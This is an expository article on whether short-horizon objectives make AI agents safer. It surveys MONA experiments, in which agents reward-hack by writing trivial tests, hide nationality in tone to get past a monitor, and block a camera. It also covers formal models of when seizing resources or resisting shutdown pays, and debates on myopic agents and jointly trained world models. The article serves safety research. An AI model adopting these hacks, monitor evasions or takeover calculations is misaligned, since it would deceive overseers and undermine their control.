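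Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram of which events influence which rewards. They prove that the agent, when choosing an action, has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all of them. The theorem assumes that approval does not depend on what actually happens later. The agent still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer, and the theorem does not rule out single-step hacks.

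Removing the incentive does not guarantee good behaviour either, because a policy might still carry out a long-term plan that it learned some other way, such as from earlier training.

### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in the number of steps over which training optimised those rewards.

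In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained on 649 programming problems, which it solved in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and another language model rated whether each one was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. It then wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about removing repeated elements from a list, it tested the empty list repeatedly and wrote a program that returned an empty list for any input. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. This pattern held across ten training runs per method.

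The model could already program well, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected which strategies it tried.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

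Ordinary RL scored higher than that, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 was favorable, citing a "very low debt-to-income ratio". Its summary for an otherwise identical English teacher was unfavorable, citing "very little disposable income". When the researchers switched only the applicants' nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed near the 0.4 limit.

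The third experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, used longer episodes in a simulated 4 × 4 grid. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every other step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both boxes. The researchers based the approval on a policy that pushes in exactly one box. They varied the number of steps over which training optimised the reward, from 1 to 50.

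The agent did not learn the hack with a one-step horizon, and the hack became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons. MONA also succeeded when training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, so it can remove a hack that an agent has already learned.

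### What MONA depends on

Approval based on outcomes can bring the hacks back. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the result of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy detected it. Each action still had a one-step objective, but the approval now carried information about what worked later.

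Several steps of optimisation can also have unexpected effects. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two paths at the start and cannot switch:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum over 2 steps | Sum over 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | 9 | −91 |

A one-step agent picks the upper path, a two-step agent picks the lower one, and a three-step agent picks the upper one again. So lengthening the horizon, like raising the discount factor, doesn't always move behaviour in one direction. An agent can also find a hack longer than its horizon by accident if the first part earns reward early.

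MONA reduces performance whenever the overseer doesn't recognise a good strategy. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In the loan experiment, MONA lowered reward by as much as 0.6 per application, but the lost reward came from discrimination that the designers wanted to prevent. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for much more capable systems whose strategies people may not understand.

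In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested whether two simple statistical classifiers, trained on steps sampled from episodes, could replace the exact approval. One classifier estimated the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it would hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

| | Ordinary RL | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
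|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data released with the original experiment, so they are not an independent replication. The last column provides little evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hack back.

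### Damage after the deadline

All three designs have trouble with an action that does great damage, but only after the deadline. Suppose a factory needs to store toxic waste. Steel drums cost 10 and a concrete vault costs 12. After ten years the drums will leak into a river and cause damage of 1,000. The agent's world model predicts the leak, but its objective covers at most one year.

Holtman's planner picks the drums because they cost 10 and the alternative costs 12. It doesn't aim to poison the river, but it would make the same choice to save a hundredth as much. Because its deadline moves, the leak falls within its one-year plan after nine years. If the reward function counts damage to the river, the agent would then pay to repack the waste if this was still possible and cost less than 1,000. The moving deadline comes too late to prevent damage that nobody can undo once the drums are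 in the ground.

BoMAI would recommend a store in writing, and its reward would depend on what the operator thought of the advice. An operator who looked only at prices would reward it for recommending the drums. The sealed room would not prevent the damage, which happens after the operator leaves and follows the advice. If the operator then started a new episode and asked for the best objection to the drums, BoMAI could earn reward by pointing out the leak. It could also earn reward for a false but convincing objection.

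With MONA, the result depends on the overseer. If the overseer foresees the leak and gives the drums an approval of −1,000, the drums score −1,010 and the vault scores −12, so training favours the vault. Without that −1,000, the drums score −10 and the vault still scores −12, so training favours the drums.

| Design | Nobody foresees the leak | The operator or overseer foresees it |
|---|---|---|
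| BoMAI | Recommends the drums | Recommends the vault |
| Short-time-horizon agent | Chooses the drums | Chooses the drums unless someone intervenes |
| MONA | Learns to choose the drums | Learns to choose the vault |

So the agent's knowledge of the leak does not protect the river in any of the designs. BoMAI and MONA both rely on human foresight, but they differ in how much an agent can gain by manipulating the human. BoMAI maximises reward over a whole episode, so it could use early messages to make the operator less worried about corrosion and then recommend the drums. MONA gives an early message no credit for a later reward, although a single misleading message could still win approval. MONA's overseer judges actions only during training, so the finished agent might choose badly when the waste is of an unfamiliar kind.

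The developer could add the predicted damage to each agent's cost, which would make all three prefer the vault. But the objective would then cover ten years for this kind of damage, and the agents would have a reason to influence the river's condition long after the original deadline.

Another option is to show the world model's forecast to the overseer, who approves or rejects the plan. Farquhar and colleagues warn that relying on a more powerful predictor can reintroduce reward hacking. In the loan experiment, a good predictor might detect the hidden signals about nationality and forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

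A narrower rule would use the forecast only to veto plans that lead to serious damage. The agent would choose the cheapest store that passed and would gain nothing from improving the river further. It could still gain from finding a cheap store whose leak the world model fails to predict, and a planner that compares thousands of designs is likely to find such a store if one exists.

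## Does a short objective make a well-informed agent safer?

Sealed rooms, short planning windows and one-step training all rely on the idea that an agent can know a great deal about the distant future and still have no reason to take control of it. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent ranks its actions only by outcomes before a deadline.
2. Gaining power, deceiving overseers and resisting shutdown pay off only after the deadline.
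3. Nothing else in the system selects actions for their later effects.

If all three hold, the agent has no reason to do these things, however much its world model knows.

### When seizing a resource pays

Suppose an agent could take over a data centre. This costs c now, brings nothing for d steps and then yields b per step. An agent whose objective covers H steps collects the yield H − d times, so the takeover pays only if

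b(H − d) > c

With c = 5, b = 1 and d = 4, H has to exceed 9. An agent with a ten-step objective gains 1 by seizing the data centre, and one with an eight-step objective loses 1.

More capable agents can work faster, meet less resistance and make better use of what they take:

| Agent | c | d | b | Seizing pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Works faster | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
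| Also meets less resistance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Also uses the resource better | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |

If a developer chose H = 8 for the original agent, the design would be safe only until the first upgrade. Upgrading the world model alone could make it unsafe, since information about which data centres are badly guarded lowers both c and d. The agent's knowledge therefore matters, because it can reveal a way to gain power that is worthwhile before the deadline.

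If H is no larger than d, the agent never gains from the takeover, however large b is. Discounting without a cut-off doesn't guarantee this. The agent gains from the original takeover when γ is above about 0.89, and if b is 100 instead of 1, it gains even at γ = 0.5.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, adds the risk of shutdown to a model of this kind. The agent earns 1 per step while it runs, and people switch it off with probability p at each step. It can instead spend one step taking over, at an extra cost C, and then earn 1 per step forever. Taking over pays if C is below

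C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first fraction is the discounted reward after a takeover. The other is the reward the agent can expect if it leaves people in control. The formula gives these limits:

| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost at which a takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 1% | Never pays |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 7.18 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Never pays |

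At γ = 0.9, the agent can gain a reason to take over when people become more willing to switch it off. An agent with γ below 0.5 never takes over in this model, even if shutdown is certain and C is zero. This result assumes that taking over uses up a step in which the agent would otherwise have earned 1. If C were zero and the agent could take over while it carried on working, it would benefit from doing so at any γ above zero. The model also assumes that takeovers always succeed, which exaggerates the incentive for an agent that might fail.

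### Power-seeking and the discount factor

These models assume that the agent has something to gain from power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common it is for a goal to make power useful. It defines the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent could collect from then on by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. It proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.

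The discount factor γ can change how often an agent prefers shutdown. In a small example, an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, where it can pick one and stay. Every state, including shutdown, has a random reward. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the next state in each direction, so it prefers shutdown half the time. With γ close to 1, it compares shutdown with the best of the nine rooms and prefers shutdown only one time in ten.

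Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor γ, but they require a strict symmetry: the larger set of options must contain an exact copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. The corridor breaks this symmetry because the agent needs an extra step to reach a room. The results that apply to more environments, including the main result about shutdown, are for γ = 1. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

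A low discount factor therefore puts an agent outside the scope of the most widely applicable results, but this does not prove that the agent is safe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, suggests that greedy agents might gather short-term power, meaning the ability to get a high reward on the next step, while far-sighted agents gather long-term power.

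Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes how much such theorems establish about any agent. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably treat Dreamland much like shutdown, so counting states is a poor guide to what it would do.

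Thorstad also points out that wanting some power is different from wanting enough power to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. So a long objective doesn't prove that an agent is dangerous, and developers can't use the theorems to work out how much safer a shorter objective would make it.

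Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. For these agents, c and d are also likely to be small, so a given limit on H protects least against the agents that give us the most reason to set one.

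### Objectives that outlast the plan

Most planners with short rollouts still rank actions partly by later outcomes. A critic, the distance to a faraway goal or a coarse higher-level planner can each extend the objective. With H = 3 and no critic, the original agent would never seize the data centre, but with an accurate critic and γ = 0.99 it would expect to lose 5 and gain about 95 by doing so. Byrnes's objection to LeCun's architecture concerns an agent with an extended objective, since the architecture's intrinsic cost counts over the long run.

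The deadline can also be later than the developer thinks. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that want whatever training rewarded, such as a high score in the current episode. It defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and these actions may span several conversations. An AI that expects its reward right after one small piece of work would have little time to disempower anyone. If it regards its whole deployment as one episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible way to score well.

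Even a slight concern for later outcomes can decide what an agent does when its options score equally well within the window. Suppose two plans score the same over five steps, but one also weakens the checks on next year's model. An agent that gives next year a weight of one millionth will choose the plan that weakens the checks. Redwood Research expects small long-term motives to have this effect, because an AI may find ways to undermine its developers that hardly reduce its reward.

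Such motives might also grow. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to make sure it wants the same thing tomorrow, while an agent that wants only its current reward does not. Redwood Research therefore thinks that long-term goals are somewhat likely to prevail if an AI with both kinds of goal reflects on what it wants. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the related concern that an ambitious goal needs to arise only once, after which it could spread to other copies of the AI through shared memory.

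### Routes to power that pay at once

Some kinds of misbehaviour benefit the agent before any reasonable deadline. Examples include the forged paperclip counts, misleading messages and resistance to an imminent shutdown described earlier.

Other people or AIs can also bring the payoff forward. Even if an agent has no long-term ambitions of its own, they can reward it now for serving theirs. Suppose sabotaging a security system would reduce the agent's reward by 5, and the benefits would come years after its deadline. The agent has no reason to do it. But if someone who cares about those years offers it a reward of 6 now, it gains 1 by accepting. Redwood Research warns that many AIs with narrow goals of this kind would be easy to manipulate because it takes so little to satisfy them.

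Redwood Research considers it nearly impossible to take over with one action. Limiting the objective to a single action would therefore block most of these routes, though bribery and a single convincing lie would still work.

A short objective has another advantage, which holds even if power pays off early. An agent that ignores what happens after the current episode has little reason to hide its motives, so developers may be able to catch it. In an "honest test", as Redwood Research calls it, developers would truthfully offer the AI full control of its own training inside an isolated computer. An AI that cares only about its current reward would set that reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would then refuse to deploy it. A schemer with long-term goals would decline the offer to protect its chance of being deployed.

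The test works only if the AI believes the offer. The AI might instead expect the developers to interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If developers did train on the results, the AI could learn to distrust honest tests or hide its motives better, and they would lose the test as a warning sign.

### Short-sighted parts with distant effects

A short-sighted agent's actions can also serve a distant goal because an outside process selects for actions that do. The population-based training described earlier selected this way among learners whose own objectives covered one step, and ordinary training may exert similar pressures. A company does the same if it runs fifty short-sighted agents and each year copies the ones that brought in the most money.

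Cooperation between an agent's actions is a less obvious route to takeover, but the agent has no incentive to cooperate in this way if it chooses each action purely for that action's reward. Suppose a takeover needs ten actions, and the tenth gives the agent control of the reward system. The agent could then reward the earlier nine retroactively, but it would gain nothing by doing so. At the earlier steps, it therefore has no reason to help. At each step, it would also prefer to leave the risk of getting caught to the other steps.

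Redwood Research is not much reassured by these obstacles, because rewarding the earlier actions would take almost no resources by then. Even slight concern for those actions, or a habit of keeping bargains that require little, would be enough to make the scheme work.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a related possibility, in which an agent gives up an immediate reward out of deference to earlier or later versions of itself. A deployed agent might conclude that it exists only because it is the kind of agent that defers to its past versions, and so pursue their aims. This depends on the agent's theory of rational choice, since an agent that considers only what its present action causes would take the reward.

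### Hubinger's case for myopic agents

The best-known dispute about short objectives took place under a post by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he proposes building *myopic* agents, which care only about their next action and not about its long-term consequences. He believes such agents could do everything people want from advanced AI and would never have a reason to deceive anyone. Developers would need tools to check that a model is myopic, and would have to use them early in training, before the model is capable of deception.

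An agent like this can still contribute to long projects. In Hubinger's example, the agent's goal is to output whatever HCH would output. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of assistants, who each have their own assistants, and so on. The agent may have to think carefully about the next ten years to work out what HCH would recommend. But its only goal is to match that recommendation, so gaining power during those years would not help it.

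Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI risk, replied that this overlooks the source of the danger. A useful AI might have to design a system of molecular machines that behaves correctly for hours or days. He argued that whatever produces such a design is doing far-sighted work, even if all its components are short-sighted. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, summarised this as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans reliably have particular far-reaching consequences, the AI must have reasoned about those consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed the summary.

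Turner later gave a reason to believe it. If one of the two roads to a shop may be closed, someone who wants to be sure of getting there needs a plan that depends on which roads are open. A complicated plan faces many such obstacles, including people who try to switch the AI off, so whatever makes the plan succeed must take them into account.

Hubinger accepted the law but denied that it counts against his proposal. His agent does reason about distant consequences, and what makes it myopic is the purpose of that reasoning. Other commenters asked where the far-sighted purpose had gone:

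- **It moves into HCH.** John Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to say that HCH had become the dangerous part, or else the part that was not capable enough. Hubinger thinks HCH is safe but probably too weak, and suggested other targets for the agent to aim at.
- **A good copy includes the faults.** The commenter dxu argued that if the process being copied would deceive people, an accurate copy would too, and an inaccurate one would probably lose the useful abilities as well. Hubinger agreed that developers must choose a process that would not deceive. They need the copy because HCH is far too slow to run directly.
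- **Training may produce a different goal.** Richard Ngo asked why an agent trained to imitate HCH would not simply adopt HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger conceded that imitation training alone would most likely fail, and said that the checks during training were there to prevent this.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could make accurate copies in time. He expected flawed copies to become deadly once people scaled them up to do enormous amounts of work.

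Hubinger pointed to LCDT to show that a safe imitator is at least possible. Under this decision rule, an agent assumes that its actions cannot influence other agents, so it would have no incentive to deceive them. Joe Collman agreed that the rule removes this incentive but expected it to make the agent useless, because the agent has to simulate people to imitate HCH and would assume that it could not affect the people in its own simulation.

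The conservation law is persuasive as a claim about reasoning, but it does not settle what the agent's objective is. Still, a planner that ignores everything after the fifth step would not produce a good ten-year plan, even with a world model that could predict that far. To get one, somebody or something has to compare plans by their results after ten years, and the safety of the whole system then depends on who or what that is.

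Carlsmith argues that people can use an AI with a short-range objective to pursue a long-range goal. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps but can't invent them, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion. The AI plans a year ahead, but it gains nothing from having power at the end of the year.

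This works only for tasks that people can check. If the AI can get approval for steps that only look good, the person gets a bad plan, though Carlsmith notes that even this is different from a plan optimised for takeover. He also accepts that such an AI may be easy to convert into a dangerous one. If a short program repeatedly prompted it for the next step towards some goal and carried out every answer, no person would be judging the steps.

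### Carelessness about late harm

An agent that doesn't care about the distant future has no interest in protecting it, as in the example of the leaky waste drums. Carlsmith observes that people want AI to avoid many such delayed harms. A company that trains a chatbot to refuse to help with bombs wants it to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. Likewise, nobody would accept an AI doing a short task in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century later.

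His answer is that people can think through the long-term effects of what the AI proposes. Farquhar and colleagues build this into training through the overseer's approval. Some late harms should also be fairly easy to avoid, because most possible futures do not include poisoned water, while very few include a particular company making a billion dollars.

Overseers have a much easier job with an agent that is indifferent to long-term damage than with one that wants to cause it. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans that work equally well in the short run, 50 of which would do serious damage in twenty years. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 and approve the other 955 plans. An agent that doesn't care which approved plan it carries out has about a 0.5% chance of picking one of the five harmful ones. An agent that wanted the damage would look for those five and choose one every time.

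The 0.5% figure is based on the assumption that harmful plans are no more attractive in the short run than safe ones. Harmful plans are often more attractive, because skipping maintenance or dumping waste saves money now. If the five plans that got past the reviewers were also the five cheapest, the careless agent would choose one of them every time too. Reviewers would therefore do better to focus on the plans that score best in the short run than to check a random sample.

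## What joint training does to the separation between modules

Limiting an agent's objective to a few steps works only if the objective is entirely in the cost function and the planner, where the limit applies. If the world model also steers the agent, a developer could set the planning horizon H to 5, remove the critic and still have an agent that favours distant outcomes. This was Vendrov's main worry about training the modules of LeCun's design together.

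### Three kinds of separation

Someone who calls an agent modular may mean that its parts have separate code, separate training or separate functions. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, has only the separate code in full:

| Kind of separation | Question | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Does each part have its own network, with defined inputs and outputs? | Yes |
| Training | Does each part's loss change only that part's parameters? | No |
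| Functions | Does each part do only the job its name suggests? | Partly |

Training adjusts MuZero's encoder, dynamics model and policy-and-value network together, even though the three could be stored in separate files. Schrittwieser and colleagues write their parameters as a single set, θ. At each predicted step, the loss adds up the errors in the reward, the policy and the value, as He, Moerland and colleagues explain in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). The loss doesn't compare the predicted latent state with what the agent observes next. A later agent, EfficientZero, adds this comparison, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

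### How a value loss reaches the world model

Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter rises. Suppose that raising one encoder parameter, w, increases the prediction error at a rate of 2 and reduces the critic's error at a rate of 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, an encoder that learns only from prediction lowers w by 0.2. If the loss includes both errors, the combined gradient is 2 − 5 = −3, and w rises by 0.3. This makes the encoder slightly worse for prediction and better for estimating value.

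The critic's error can bring in outcomes from far beyond the rollout, such as the final result of a board game in MuZero's case.

Of the two routes described earlier, route A has a remaining cost of 10 after step 1, and route B has a remaining cost of 4. A value loss trains the encoder to make the two states easy to tell apart. This does no harm if the cost function depends only on physical facts, such as whether the robot has hit something. But if the cost is a distance in latent space, that distance can come to include the difference in later costs, and a three-step planner may then pick route B. Destrade and colleagues produced this effect on purpose when they trained latent distance to act as a value.

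Developers can block this route with a *stop-gradient*, which lets the critic read the latent state but keeps the critic's errors from changing the encoder.

### Value equivalence

There is a good reason to let the objective shape the world model. A network of limited size cannot predict everything, so it seems wasteful to predict details that never affect the agent's score. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. To evaluate a policy π in state s, a planner averages

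r(s, a) + γv(s′)

over the actions a that π might choose and the next states s′ that the model predicts. Here r is the reward and v is a value function. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always produce the same averages.

For example, suppose a robot that leaves the hall always ends up in the kitchen, and it assigns the kitchen and the study the same value, 7. A model that wrongly predicts the study gives the same result, r + 7γ, so it works as well for this task as an accurate model. The owner then adds a guardrail against carrying knives into the kitchen, where a child is playing. The planner approves the trip with a knife because the model predicts that the robot will end up in the study.

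Adding policies and value functions rules out more of these wrong models. If the rewards are known and there are S states and A actions, then m independent policies and k independent value functions leave at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

dimensions in which a value-equivalent model can vary. With ten states, two actions and two policies, five value functions leave up to 100 dimensions, and ten leave none, so only the true model remains. A model that has to serve many different objectives is therefore more likely to be accurate than one that serves a single objective.

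Grimm and colleagues also prove that ordinary training for accuracy can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents it as an advantage that a model can leave out parts of the environment unrelated to the task. This is a drawback for guardrails, which often concern things the original reward omitted, such as bystanders.

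### Accurate models that control badly

Engineers also have a practical motive for joint training. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes a conflict in standard agents, where the world model is trained to be accurate but users want the planner to earn reward. The researchers trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a running task. Planners with more accurate models tended to earn more reward when the researchers measured accuracy on expert recordings, but not when they measured it across the full range of states.

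They then took a pole-balancing model whose planner earned a reward of 176 and tried to make it fail by changing only its last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters. They used an automatic search to find versions of this layer that lowered the reward without lowering accuracy on recorded data. The reward fell to 98, while measured accuracy rose slightly.

The planner and the reward function had stayed the same, so the small change in the world model was enough to redirect the agent. A developer who checked only the prediction error would not have noticed the change. The search in this experiment aimed for low reward, but a search for high long-run reward could also redirect the agent through similarly small changes to the world model.

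Lambert and colleagues reduced the mismatch by giving more weight to prediction errors near an expert's route. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good route in advance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey many other remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often tolerable for an agent with one task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

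### What MuZero's model learned

He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model predicts the total reward of action sequences. They trained 30 agents on pole balancing, 30 on landing a simulated spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The predictions were almost perfect for very short sequences, but the errors grew with length, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The errors were also larger for sequences that the agent itself was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

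The researchers then removed the value network from the search, so it had to rely on the model's predictions. They compared the learned model with the real dynamics, both with and without guidance from MuZero's policy. Without guidance, search with the learned model worked to some extent for pole balancing, though much worse than with the real dynamics, and failed completely at landing and Breakout. With guidance, search with the learned model beat the policy alone at pole balancing and landing, but not at Breakout.

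Part of the model's apparent skill therefore came from the policy, which kept the search among familiar actions where the predictions were reliable. Moving the model to a different planner would remove that protection. He et al. suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving its policy and value networks a richer internal representation, and only to a limited extent by supporting search. If they are right, the model works partly as an extension of those networks.

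### A world model trained to be optimistic

In MuZero, distortions of the world model are a side effect. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on the same objective, which makes distortion part of the method. Both maximise the discounted sum of

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q)

plus a constant, where r is the reward, p is the real probability of the next state and q is the probability the model gives it. The agent does not know p, so a classifier estimates the ratio by learning to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. The log(p/q) term penalises the policy for relying on events that are less likely in reality than in the model. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return.

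The best model under this objective predicts the wrong probabilities wherever chance plays a role. It multiplies the real probability of each possible future by that future's total reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a robot crosses a busy hall. Half the time it gets through, for a total reward of 9, and half the time it bumps into someone, for a total reward of 1. The products are 4.5 and 0.5, so the model predicts a 90% chance of getting through and a 10% chance of a collision. An overseer who blocks any plan with a collision risk above 20% would let the robot go, although the real risk is 50%.

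In a small grid where random noise pushed the agent equally in all directions, the learned model predicted noise that pushed it towards the goal. The agent learned this task faster than one that had the correct model. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot arm before the arm touched it. This task involves no chance, so in theory the model should have been exact, but the network was too small to represent the dynamics perfectly, and the objective biased its errors towards success.

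The proof holds for the policy because the log(p/q) term corrects for the model's optimism, but someone who reads only the predicted states doesn't get that correction. Vendrov's argument for inspecting plans relies on predictions that don't depend on the agent's goal, and this model's predictions depend on it by design.

### LeWAM: learning to predict and act together

Joint training does not have to involve reward. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, extend LeWorldModel with a policy and train everything in one stage on recordings without rewards. The loss is

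prediction error + action error + λ × SIGReg

where λ sets the weight of SIGReg, the term that prevents collapse. For the action error, the network learns to turn random noise into the next ten actions of the recording. The prediction and action branches share one encoder, so both errors shape the latent state. Only the action branch receives the goal picture.

LeWAM's planner samples whole plans from the action branch and improves them with gradients through the prediction branch. LeWorldModel's planner starts from random actions instead.

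| | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Success, contact-rich tasks | 28.6% | 89.7% |
| Success, goals 100 steps away | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| Success, average of ten tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Plans per second | 1.6 | 52.5 |

These gains combine the effects of joint training, better starting plans and a different search method. A test on four tasks in which the policy acted without planning comes closer to isolating the encoder's effect. The policy succeeded 86.7% of the time with the jointly trained encoder, and 79.0% or 75.8% with two versions of a frozen image encoder. Joint training therefore seems to help, but by much less than the full jump from 28.6% to 89.7%.

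Fu and colleagues also tested whether the world model still worked by itself, by removing the action branch and planning with the cross-entropy method on the world model's predictions alone. This planner did about as well as LeWorldModel at pushing a T-shaped block and better at moving a cube. The two branches therefore kept recognisably different functions despite being trained together.

The latent states had changed, however. The researchers measured this with *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to read a quantity from the latent state. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. In the block-pushing task, the score for the agent's position and movement rose from 0.80 with LeWorldModel to 0.86 with LeWAM, and for the next actions it rose from 0.29 to 0.40. The score for the block fell from 0.95 to 0.90.

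LeWAM's action loss rewards only imitation, so its encoder receives no training signal from a long-run reward or critic. The demonstrators' actions may reflect preparation for later steps, but the loss adds no reward for distant results. If a developer later fine-tuned the policy on long-run reward, the gradient would reach the world model through the shared encoder unless a stop-gradient blocked it.

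An unrelated Nvidia model, also called LeWAM, provides a cleaner test. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, compare it with a frozen LeWorldModel to which they added the same kind of action network. Linear probes recovered the state of the robot and objects better from the jointly trained latent state on all four tasks below:

| Task | Frozen LeWorldModel | Nvidia's LeWAM |
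|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Lift a cube | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Move a can | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Fit a square nut | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Moving distractors were added to each scene, and the probes could not recover them from either model, so a guardrail about such objects would fail with both designs. The planner also depended on the policy, much as in MuZero. It exploited errors in the world model when it searched over raw actions, and it did better when it searched only over the random noise that the policy turns into actions.

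### Pipelines that freeze the world model

V-JEPA 2-AC uses a frozen encoder and a predictor trained without rewards, so no task loss could change either. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TC-WM, which also builds on a frozen image encoder. TC-WM compresses the encoder's output into a smaller latent state and aligns part of that state with the robot's joint positions. The agent uses the distance to the goal only when planning. The paper contrasts this with TD-MPC2 and MuZero, where rewards shape the latent states.

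Other designs freeze only some parts, or do so late. Dreamer 4, for example, freezes most of its network only after it has learned to predict rewards.

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) first trains a world model on videos without action labels, then trains it jointly with a policy. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder supplies the prediction targets, so the action loss cannot change them. On the hardest long tasks, this design succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for π0.5, the VLA model it builds on.

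PLaW-VLA's world model receives the written instruction and past images, but no candidate action. If the instruction is to fold a towel, it predicts a future in which the robot folds the towel. The prediction already contains part of the plan, and a planner could not use it to compare folding the towel with leaving it alone. Freezing the encoder keeps the representation used for the predictions fixed, but the predictions still depend on the goal.

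### Functions that move between parts

Giving a network several modules does not ensure that each takes on a distinct job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with artificial tasks. In one, the network received two numbers and a label that determined which weighted sum of the numbers was correct. There were as many modules as weighted sums, so ideally each module would learn one.

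Assigning a rule to each module by hand greatly improved performance on tasks with many rules. When the modules had to divide the work themselves through end-to-end training, they specialised poorly and did only slightly better than a single large network. In one example, one module was never active, while another handled two rules.

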